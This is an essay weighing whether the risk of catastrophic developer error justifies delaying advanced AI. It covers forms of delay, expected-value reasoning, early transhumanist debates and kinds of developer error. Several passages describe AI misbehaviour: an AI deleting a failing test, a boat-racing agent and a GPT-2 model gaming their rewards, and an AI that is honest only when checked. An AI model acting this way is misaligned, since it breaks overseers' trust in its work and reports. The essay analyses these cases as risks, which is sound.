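# Whether the Risk of Catastrophic Developer Error Justifies Delaying Advanced AI

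## The question and its terms

A company that can build a very capable AI system has to decide when to launch it. It can launch now and accept some chance that a mistake in the system's design or training kills everyone, or it can spend time looking for mistakes and launch a safer system later. During the delay, people will keep dying of cancer, dementia and old age, and some of them might have lived if the system had arrived sooner and worked.

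Suppose the company's engineers put the chance of a fatal mistake at 10 per cent today and think a year's work would bring it down to 8. The delay would then reduce the risk to every person on Earth by two percentage points. Whether that justifies waiting depends on how many lives the system would have saved during the year, whether the engineers' figures can be trusted, what rival companies do in the meantime, and how much weight to give people who do not exist yet.

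The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the decision about when to develop superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Each day without surgery adds a small risk of death. Surgery carries a large immediate risk but offers many healthy years if it succeeds, and waiting may allow the patient to find a better surgeon. Bostrom prefers this to the more common comparison with Russian roulette, because a player who puts the revolver down is out of danger, whereas about 170,000 people a day would still die in a world without superintelligence. The surgery comparison leaves out the fact that a developer, unlike the patient, puts everyone's life at risk.

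The choice is now a practical one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data from Anthropic and found that the company's Claude models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself, with human researchers still in control. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind backed a slower pace of development.

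### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost everything a skilled human mind can do. A single system could keep a firm's accounts, debug its software and learn a third trade within a month. Definitions differ on how capable the AI must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires the ability of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

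Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A superintelligence might find in a week a treatment for Alzheimer's disease that would take the best human laboratories decades. Definitions of this term vary too. One reprinted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) places a superintelligence at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Bostrom declines to define either term precisely because, he says, nothing in his paper depends on the exact definitions. The argument for delay doesn't depend on them much either, since it applies to any system powerful enough that people could not undo a serious mistake after launch.

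Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, or people generally, would want it to pursue. If a programmer asks an AI to make a failing test pass, an aligned system repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the test. Researchers use the word in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it in terms of intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to fall on behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a usage in which an aligned system is one that reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, so that improving alignment comes close to improving the product. When a company announces progress on alignment, it may therefore have shown that its model follows instructions better, which is weaker evidence about how the model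 would behave if it had much more power and nobody could correct it.

A developer error is a mistake in designing, training, testing or releasing an AI system that causes harm the developers did not intend. A terrorist using AI to make a pathogen is a different problem, though delay may also affect that risk.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A plague that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. The wording derives from Bostrom (2003), who describes in *Astronomical Waste* an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents this alongside a later version, which refers to the potential for "desirable future development". The word "desirable" matters when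 the danger is AI. A misaligned superintelligence would itself be intelligent and come from Earth, and it might go on to do a great deal. Under the later wording, its success is plainly a catastrophe if nothing it does is worth having.

Catastrophes of this kind need not kill everyone. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described a collapse so complete that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a worldwide totalitarian regime from which humanity never escapes. Ord also pointed out that people have usually made dangerous technologies safer by trial and error, which fails here because there is no next attempt after an existential catastrophe. That is one reason people want the safety work done before launch.

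A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example that an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk is a one-off risk from taking a step, such as launching the first superintelligence. A state risk is a reason to hurry, since people who leave a dangerous condition sooner spend less time exposed to it. A transition risk alone is no reason to hurry or to wait. It stays the same size unless people work to reduce it, so the case for delay depends on what they do while they wait.

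The distinction is less clear in practice. Bostrom grants that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and deployments, but he treats it as one event to keep the model simple. Waiting also has state risks. Nuclear weapons would still exist during a pause, and AI systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping more people produce biological weapons.

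How bad extinction would be depends on whose welfare counts. The total view counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live, including people whose existence depends on what we do. On this view, if humanity died out in 2040, most of the loss would be the later lives that never began. The person-affecting view counts only the welfare of people who exist or will exist whatever we do, and doesn't count it as a loss if possible people are never born. The same extinction would then be terrible only because it would cut short the lives of the people it killed. In practice, the person-affecting view comes close to counting only people now alive, because almost any large decision changes who has children and when, and therefore who is born. Bostrom observed in 2003 that such a decision would typically make no future person better or worse off.

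The practical answer depends heavily on whether one holds the total view or the person-affecting view. Bostrom concluded in *Astronomical Waste* that a utilitarian who holds the total view should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, while one who holds the person-affecting view has to balance people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, written 23 years later, adopts the person-affecting view, leaves the total view for future work, and often favours launching early even at high risk. The two papers' conclusions are compatible, although reading them side by side could suggest that Bostrom had changed his mind.

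### Four kinds of delay

People who argue about delay often have different things in mind.

Slower research means that laboratories keep training and improving models but let capability grow more slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this "pacing", which "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

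A pause before training delays one particular system. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Pausing at this point is attractive because the worrying system does not exist yet, so nobody can steal it or lose control of it, but this also means nobody can examine it.

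In a pause between capability and release, the developer has trained the system and tests it while holding it back from general use. Anthropic did something like this earlier in 2026, when it limited the release of its Mythos model because the model posed cybersecurity threats. Bostrom has the most hope for this kind of pause. He expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks and months after researchers have the real system, and in many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then stop for a while. But a model can do a good deal before release. The acceleration that METR measured came from models that Anthropic was using internally and had not released. Holding back release protects against a fatal error that appears only when the public uses the model, but protects much less against one that can do its damage inside the company, through a model that is helping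 to build its successor.

A permanent ban would forbid anyone from ever building the technology. The best-known proposal close to this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for nations to outlaw advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty has no end date, though Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait. A ban without an end date may look the same in law as a permanent one, but it gives up all the benefits only if it is never lifted. On the definition above, a ban that lasted forever could arguably itself be an existential catastrophe, if superintelligence is the only way for humanity to reach most of its potential.

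An argument for one of these delays may not support the others. Amodei wants slower research and has postponed a training run, but in the essay announcing the postponement he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Bostrom would often speed research up and then pause before release. Both favour some delay, but they would disagree about what a laboratory should do next month.

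### The argument for delay

The argument has five premises.

1. A developer error could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. The probability of such an error is not negligible.
3. The loss would far exceed the cost of waiting.
4. Waiting lowers the probability of the error.
5. Developers or governments can carry out the delay without making things worse.

If all five hold, developers should delay. The sections that follow examine the premises in turn.

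A little algebra helps to show how they fit together, and where the wording is looser than it looks. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if a developer launches now, and *q* the probability if the developer launches after the delay. Let *L* be the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and *C* everything that the delay costs, including deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented and any state risk that builds up meanwhile. For someone who goes by expected value, delay is worth it when

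(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

The probability of error matters here only insofar as waiting reduces it. A 20 per cent risk that no amount of work would change is no reason to launch later rather than sooner, though it might be a reason never to launch. But if a month of testing would halve a 2 per cent risk, that could be an excellent reason to wait a month. The second premise matters mainly because it limits how much risk a delay could remove.

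The third premise also needs to be more precise, because it can be true without justifying a delay. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 100 times the loss from waiting, which surely counts as "far exceeding" it, and the delay would lower the risk by half a percentage point. The expected benefit is then 0.005 × 100, or half the loss from waiting, so the delay isn't justified even though every premise is true as worded. The conclusion follows only if the ratio of the two losses is greater than one divided by the reduction in risk, which is 200 in this example. People who hold the total view will say that the real ratio is vastly greater, but people who hold the person-affecting view have to calculate whether it is high enough.

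The argument for delay can fail on the feasibility premise alone. If a careful company waits and a careless one launches in its place, *q* may be higher than *p*, in which case the delay has both lost lives and added risk. Much of the political resistance to a slowdown rests on this objection. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, warned that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Someone who objects on these grounds can accept everything that Yudkowsky and Soares believe about the danger and still think that a delay by one company or one country is a mistake.

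The premises also don't determine how long to wait. Each additional month of delay leads to roughly the same number of deaths, but probably adds less safety than the month before, because researchers solve the easier problems first. Someone could therefore accept the argument for a six-month delay but not for a twenty-year one.

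## How transhumanists came to argue about speed and caution

The dispute began among transhumanists who badly wanted superintelligence. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other limits of human biology, including those of the mind. In the 1990s many of them met on a mailing list run by the Extropians, a largely libertarian group led by the philosopher Max More, who later proposed a "proactionary principle" to defend the freedom to innovate. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), today's transhumanist futurism began on that list, and some of its best-known members were still debating AI with one another this year.

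Singularitarians were transhumanists who thought the Singularity mattered more than everything else on the list's agenda. The Singularity, an idea they took from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change expected to follow. Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that humans outpaced other animals because they can try things out in their heads instead of waiting for natural selection to test them in the world, and that machines running the same kind of simulation much faster would outpace humans in turn. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

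Worley, in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, used the example of an AI that designs computer chips to explain the expected runaway self-improvement. The AI designs a chip twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then needs only half as long to design the next. If the first chip took a year, the second would take six months and the third three, so an endless series of doublings would fit into two years. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings, but a few dozen would be enough to change the world.

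Transhumanists wanted the Singularity soon because people were dying. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, named the death rate of 150,000 people a day, or about 55 million a year, as one of the main moral reasons for the Singularity. Worley thought the current chance of disaster was high but explicitly rejected delay, arguing that the research that brought the Singularity closer would also make it safer. If so, a faster project would save more lives without reducing safety. But people might learn how to build a powerful mind well before they learn how to control its goals.

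### AI before nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky now wants nations to outlaw advanced AI, but in early 1999, when he was 19, he wanted it built as fast as possible. This was because he expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves, to destroy humanity unless a superintelligence arrived in time to prevent it. One fear was "grey goo", an accident in which such machines consume everything within reach, but Yudkowsky thought nanowar, their large-scale military use, was far more likely.

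Den Otter (1999) quoted Yudkowsky's figures in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* in order to dispute them. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He thought nanowar could come as early as 2003, and most realistically before 2015. His most realistic date for superintelligence was 2020, reached by a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and keeps redesigning itself until it is far above it. He thought his own project might get there by 2006 if everything went well.

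*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) estimated when nanotechnology, AI and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, would each arrive if progress continued at its current rate and neither of the others arrived first. The estimates were about 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. Yudkowsky thought uploading was too far behind to catch up, but that AI would be easier to accelerate with money and programmers, so he set 2010 as the target for AI and preferred 2005. He presented these dates as a deadline rather than a forecast, an attitude he had expressed earlier in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which said that futurists see possibilities and Singularitarians see goals. He wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020.

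The plan described an arms race in which powerful organisations would rush to develop nanoweapons, try to keep others from getting them, and use them for blackmail or attack. Yudkowsky thought that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made war unlikely, and that nanoweapons did not. If nanotechnology still arrived before AI, he wanted survival stations in space and a seed AI designed in advance to run on the very powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He also told supporters to be ready to fight regulation of AI, and to evade it if it passed. A slowdown proposed today would probably meet some resistance of this kind from people who sincerely believe that delay will kill everyone.

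Den Otter thought Yudkowsky had ranked the dangers the wrong way round. He wrote that nanotechnology was fairly stupid technology in the hands of fairly stupid people, whereas a superintelligence would have everyone completely at its mercy. He wanted to delay the Singularity, almost whatever the consequences, and wait on Mars until he could become superintelligent himself. This was hopeless as a policy for humanity because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, everyone else could reason the same way and sabotage him. Den Otter's comparison of the two dangers was a better argument. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that grey goo would certainly not decide to spare anyone, while a superintelligence might, and that delay also made a deadly war more likely. He concluded that people should build AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

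That conclusion follows from his assumptions, though it sounds reckless. As before, *p* is the risk of launching now and *q* is the risk of launching after more safety work. The chance that nanowar kills everyone during the wait is *w*. Launching now gives humanity a 1 − *p* chance of survival. Waiting gives (1 − *w*) × (1 − *q*), because people have to survive both the war and the launch. If the extra work makes AI no safer, *p* and *q* are equal, and any risk of war is a reason to hurry, however dangerous AI is.

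In 1999 Yudkowsky came close to believing that extra work to make a superintelligence friendly would make no difference. Xiaoguang Li, another list member, accepted the danger of nanowar but put the chance that humanity would be insignificant to a superintelligence above 99 per cent. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: >H: The next 100 months*, replied that he didn't know, but would put humanity's odds between 10 and 60 per cent. He added that if people could create benevolent superintelligences at all, it would be because nothing stood in the way, and it would take no heroic effort. By January 2001 he had changed his mind. In the message that gave the daily death toll, he listed the possible need for additional work to make a superintelligence friendly among the positions he had changed.

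If safety work can improve the chance of surviving a launch, whether to wait depends on the size of that improvement and the risk of nanowar during the wait. Suppose the chance of surviving an immediate launch is 40 per cent, which is inside Yudkowsky's range. If the risk of nanowar during the wait is 70 per cent, even perfect safety work can't justify waiting, because the overall chance of survival can't exceed 30 per cent. If that risk is 10 per cent, waiting is worthwhile once the extra work raises the chance of surviving the launch to 45 per cent.

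The case for haste rested on the forecast of war, which was wrong. Nanowar did not come in 2003 or by 2015, and AI is now far ahead of self-replicating nanotechnology, though nobody followed the plan. A developer who had a seed AI ready in 2005 and accepted those 40 per cent odds would have risked everyone's life to escape a war that still had not come twenty years later. There were signs at the time that the forecast was weak. Yudkowsky admitted in *The Plan to Singularity* that he found it hard to visualise how the descent into chaos would happen. Within a few years he also moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008, partly because, as he explained in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he had cut his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of a thousand or more.

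The argument's form is still sound: a large enough state risk can justify taking a transition risk early. Someone who worries about engineered pandemics or nuclear war can replace *w* with their own figure, but they would need much better evidence for it than Yudkowsky had.

Nick Bostrom made a more careful version of the argument, which depended much more on the order in which the technologies arrived than on dates. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he warned that programmers might mistakenly give a superintelligence a goal that led it to annihilate humanity, for instance by turning the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. But he thought humanity would have to face this danger at some point. A superintelligence that worked could shorten the vulnerable period between the first dangerous nanotechnological replicators and adequate defences against them, whereas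 having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. For example, if each technology carried a one-in-five chance of extinction and a successful superintelligence removed the danger from nanotechnology, humanity's chance of survival would be 80 per cent with superintelligence first and 64 per cent with nanotechnology first.

This assumes that the danger from superintelligence stays the same however long people prepare for it. With these figures, developing nanotechnology first would break even only if the extra time let researchers eliminate the risk from superintelligence completely, so Bostrom's ordering holds even if one is quite optimistic about safety work. It would not hold if *w* were much smaller. *Astronomical Waste*, which argued for putting safety before speed, followed a year later.

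### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, shared many of these fears. A conversation in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had persuaded him that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) observed that a bomb explodes only once, while a robot, an engineered organism or a nanobot might copy itself. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas Joy expected the new technologies to let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Dixon (2000), in *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems*, reported that Joy therefore raised the possibility of voluntary relinquishment, in which scientists would give up research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

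Kurzweil (2000) responded that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. Yudkowsky had argued similarly in his reply to Li the year before. He wrote that profit, idealism and general technical progress were all driving the development of AI and nanotechnology, and that both would keep getting easier to build until one person could do it.

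Joy's remedy is difficult on his own premise. If knowledge alone is enough to build dangerous technologies, voluntary relinquishment has to hold everywhere, and the people most likely to ignore it are the ones he feared most. So far, though, the premise has fit advanced AI badly. The most capable systems depend on huge data centres and very large budgets, which governments can find and regulate much more easily than an amateur's laboratory. Joy's opponents also went too far in calling development inevitable. Even if somebody will eventually build a technology, it may matter a great deal whether they do so this year or in twenty years.

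### Yudkowsky stops

In late 2002 Yudkowsky looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that, to the extent they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone. He had already accepted that Friendly AI, then the name for a superintelligence designed to be reliably good for humanity, was a problem that needed work, but had kept planning to build AI. Now he decided that he was not ready to write code and did not know how to do it safely.

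In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) tried to explain why this had taken so long. It was partly a matter of status, because AI researchers got some respect for saying "I'm ready to write code, just give me the funding" but none for saying "I don't know how to do this yet". The deeper reason was that he had never really believed the Singularity could fail. He had accepted that nanotechnology might kill everyone first, but he thought that if humanity survived to create a superintelligence, the superintelligence would be too intelligent to go wrong. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen and still doesn't wear a seat belt.

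The essay contains both a confession and an argument for delay. The argument's first point is that even the best project may be unsafe. Yudkowsky wrote that he had finally understood he was "not being graded on a curve". Suppose ten teams are trying to build a superintelligence. Nine have a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the most careful has a 90 per cent chance. The careful team can truthfully say it is the safest in the world, but it will probably kill everyone if it launches.

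Yudkowsky also thought that researchers feared their rivals more vividly than their own mistakes. They could picture the headline announcing that someone else had succeeded, and the founders among them knew that companies run out of money. Six billion deaths caused by their own program seemed less real to them. He thought this biased their argument that a pause for safety would hand victory to less careful projects. Yudkowsky conceded that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. Even if he was right, the bias would be a reason to check their argument more carefully, but wouldn't refute it. Carl Shulman wrote in the comments that the argument from a more reckless competitor was not wrong in itself, but went wrong when people used it in a biased way.

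Yudkowsky's third point was that someone who does not understand how a mind works cannot see how a design for one will fail, and so underestimates the danger of going ahead. He had once written careful arguments for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake, and they had looked good to him only because he did not yet know what the mistake would do. When he warned others, they asked how he could be sure that their designs would not work. He compared this to asking how someone can be sure of not winning the lottery. He decided that the only thing that could have saved him was a rule of not proceeding until he knew positively that it was safe.

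The point about ignorance doesn't depend on the failed dates, though they are another good example of it. Yudkowsky understood the politics and engineering of nanotechnology no better than he understood minds, and his confidence about nanowar made gambling on AI look prudent. The rule he drew from the point about ignorance is harder to defend, because ignorance alone doesn't show that a design is deadly. He could treat the odds as a lottery only because he believed very few possible designs would be safe. He also didn't consider in the essay what would happen to someone who refused to move while a real nanowar approached.

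The rule also set a high standard. When Samantha Atkins asked whether any human could be completely certain that an AI would not destroy humanity, Yudkowsky said he did not expect certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what friendliness meant, a mathematical proof that the AI would be friendly if its chips worked properly, and a way to describe what would happen when it modified itself. He could imagine humanity surviving an attempt to meet that standard, but not an attempt to meet a lower one. Companies now release powerful models without any such definition, proof or description.

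### The exchange with Shane Legg

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made the most useful objection in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He said that trying to solve friendliness before building AGI was risky, because a researcher without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so anyone who insisted on solving it beforehand was unlikely to build AGI first.

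Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that there was no point in reaching AGI sooner unless the outcome was good, and that a team that left out friendliness to save time would only reach disaster earlier. Yudkowsky added that friendliness determined which AGI designs were worth considering, so it could not be treated as a module to attach to a finished system. He urged Legg to forget about rivals and deadlines, because having less time did not make the problem easier.

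Legg was not satisfied, because he thought a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods was unlikely to affect the future at all. If somebody was going to launch a superintelligence, he preferred one that "will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He wanted people to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI, whoever built it.

Nesov replied with an analogy to finding a 150-bit key. If you have the first 100 bits, finding ten more at the last minute doesn't help, because the lock stays shut until you have all of them. He accepted that a plan known to have a 1 per cent chance of working would be worth using if doom were otherwise 99.9 per cent certain. But he thought such plans would be very rare, since anyone who understood the problem well enough to be sure of the 1 per cent could probably do much better.

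Legg and Nesov disagreed about how safety improves with effort. Legg assumed that each piece of work would make catastrophe somewhat less likely, so a leading laboratory that spent three extra months on testing would be doing something worthwhile. Nesov assumed that work would make almost no difference until researchers had solved nearly the whole problem. On his view, three extra months would achieve almost nothing unless they happened to be the last three needed, and people who want safety should ask for either a very long delay or none.

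Events have favoured Legg's view of the race. The most capable systems have come from large companies, including his own, and the small group that wanted to settle the theory first has not done so. Much safety research now consists of experiments on actual models, as he would have hoped. But nobody has launched a superintelligence, so his belief that partial safety is worth having remains untested where it matters most. Nesov's first reply also still stands: beating a rival helps only if the winner's system is less likely to cause a catastrophe than the rival's would have been.

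A commenter called Yvain suggested a compromise. An AI built by a team that had thought about friendliness would already be safer than one built by a team that hadn't, so the careful team should continue its research until the last moment at which it could still win, then go as fast as it could. Yudkowsky answered that the competition did not intimidate him much. He thought there was an upper limit to how intelligent and knowledgeable a person could be and still rush ahead, and he described this as the last thread of hope. In his view, anyone able to build a dangerous AI would tend to see the danger, as he had, and stop.

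Yudkowsky admitted that he was generalising from his own case. William Quixote, another commenter, later gave two reasons to doubt him. First, intelligent people can have different values, and some will accept more risk to others, as oil executives seem to. Second, a person with good values may work for an institution that pushes them to act against those values. The second reason fits the leading laboratories of 2026 fairly well. Their heads took the danger seriously enough to endorse a slower pace in September, but their companies are still building more capable systems.

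## What a catastrophic developer error is

If one of these companies launched a system that killed everyone, "error" might not be the right word for what its staff did, because although none of them would have wanted that outcome, some would have known it was possible.

A developer error is catastrophic if it causes an existential catastrophe that the developers did not intend. Borderline cases matter because different kinds of harm need different remedies, and more time before launch helps with only some kinds of harm.

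### Misuse and structural harm

Misuse is the easiest to separate from developer error, because the person using the model wants the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines misuse in roughly this way and divides unintended harm by what the AI knows. In "misalignment", the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving a confident answer that it knows is wrong. In a "mistake", the AI does not know that it will cause harm, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line that it did not know needed maintenance.

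Misalignment and an AI's own mistakes both count as developer errors, because in both cases the developers built a system that did something they did not want. Shah and colleagues think severe harm is much less likely to come from the AI's mistakes than from misalignment, since ordinary testing works well when there is no adversary. Most of the argument about catastrophic error is therefore about misalignment.

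Some harm is not caused by any one person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call a risk structural when changing one person's behaviour would leave it about the same. One of their examples is the European railway timetables of 1914, which by some accounts pushed governments to mobilise quickly and completely, although the trains worked as intended. An AI version might be a war in which two countries' systems follow their generals' orders and the fighting kills everyone. One developer spending another year on testing would do little to prevent such a war.

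Structural pressure can also cause errors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped a little, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

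### A known 10 per cent risk

Suppose a team believes its system has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, launches it anyway, and everyone dies. This case is plausible because people at the companies that would launch such systems have estimated risks of similar size, though none of their estimates is for a single launch. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Amodei has given a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20 per cent.

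In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that calling a catastrophic developer error an "accident" is too lenient. He wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will trade some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, wanted to keep some word for cases where the people who turned on the AI did not want it to kill anyone, because newcomers tend to assume that talk of extinction must be about people who want to cause it. Krueger still disagreed, answering that a known side effect is not an accident.

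Criminal law has finer categories. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template, someone knowingly causes a death only if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it, as *The Essence of Culpability* explains. The team at 10 per cent is far short of that certainty. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a risk that is both substantial and unjustifiable. The risk must be unjustifiable so that the definition doesn't cover cases like surgery. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* notes that a person may create even a substantial risk without recklessness when serving a proper purpose. So before calling the team reckless, one has to decide whether the benefits of launching justified the risk, which is what supporters and opponents of delay disagree about.

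The flaw and the decision to launch are separate questions. The team suspects that something may be wrong with its system but does not know what. If there is a flaw, it is a developer error, and more time might have uncovered it. The decision to launch despite the risk may also have been reckless, but the remedy for that is probably a law or a change of incentives, since people willing to launch at a 10 per cent risk may not use extra time well. A team that knew of a specific fatal flaw and launched without repairing it would be reckless or worse, and its failure would hardly count as an error.

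The 10 per cent case therefore counts as a catastrophic developer error. If only unforeseen catastrophes counted, a company could avoid being accused of error by publishing a risk estimate before each launch.

### Four kinds of error

A developer can give a system the wrong goal. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and converts the solar system into a computer to do so, killing everyone, including the person who asked. He describes the mistake as promoting a subgoal to a supergoal. People want the answer to a problem for the sake of other things, which limit how much they would give up for it. A system whose final goal is the answer has no such limit. In a harmless case at OpenAI, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect points instead of finishing the race, and scored on average 20 per cent higher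 than human players.

Even when developers choose the right goal, they can implement it incorrectly, so that the code does something other than what they meant. A typo or a badly merged file may be enough to cause this.

A system can also fail to generalise, behaving well in the situations it met in training and badly in new ones. For example, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to write text that a classifier would score highly. The classifier had learned from Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. Without a further constraint, the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily", because the classifier had learned from real reviews and had not learned to give nonsense a low score. A more worrying case would be an AI that developers train only where they can check its work. It might learn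 to be honest, or to be honest only when somebody is checking, and developers could not tell the difference from its behaviour in training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that AGI trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively.

Finally, developers can wrongly judge that a system is safe. Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), quotes the commenter Wei Dai's worry that somebody will prove a design safe, but the proof will be wrong or will rest on a wrong definition of safety. Cryptographers still make both mistakes after decades of practice. This kind of misjudgement causes harm only when it lets one of the other errors through, so most catastrophes would involve at least two errors. The team that launches at a correctly estimated 10 per cent risk is an exception,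 since it has judged the risk accurately and gone ahead.

### The reversed sign

OpenAI had a real implementation error in 2019, while Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People looked at four possible continuations of a passage and picked the best. From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, a second program that predicts how much people will like a text. They then adjusted GPT-2 to score highly on

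*R* = *r* − *βK*, where *K* = log(*π*/*ρ*).

Here *r* is the reward model's rating of a continuation, and *π* and *ρ* are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model, respectively, give to it. *K* is large when the new model gives high probability to text that the original would rarely have written. Because the original had learned to write ordinary English, subtracting *βK* penalises gibberish. The constant *β* sets the size of the penalty.

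While reorganising the code, somebody introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The simplest explanation is that the bug flipped the sign of *R* as a whole and also of the penalty inside it, so the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty. The table shows the effect with invented ratings and *β* = 0.1.

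| Continuation | *r* | *K* | Intended: *r* − 0.1*K* | Whole reward reversed: −*r* + 0.1*K* | Penalty reversed as well: −*r* − 0.1*K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful English | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| Sexually explicit English | −4 | 2 | −4.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 60 | −7 | 7 | −5 |

Cheerful English scores highest under the intended formula. If the whole reward changes sign, gibberish scores highest, and anyone who saw the output would know that something had broken. With both reversals, the highest score goes to fluent text that people hate.

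The human raters had been instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, however positive its attitude, so the model quickly learned to write nothing but sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the opening was. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have let any rater halt the run.

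The bug is good evidence that a competent team, which in this case included Dario Amodei, can reverse a system's goal by accident. Fluent output is also no sign of a sound goal, since the model still wrote fluent English after its goal was reversed. The researchers' care made the result worse, because they had taught the reward model what people found most objectionable, and the reversed formula rewarded it. With a superintelligence, a reversal like this could in principle lead to something worse than extinction.

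This incident is weak evidence about catastrophe. The model could only write short passages of text, and it did nothing to stop anyone from correcting the code and retraining it. Anyone who had been awake to read a few samples would have noticed the problem. An error that makes everything as bad as possible is about the easiest kind to find, and developers should worry more about one that leaves the system's behaviour looking right. We also can't infer from a single anecdote how often such bugs occur.

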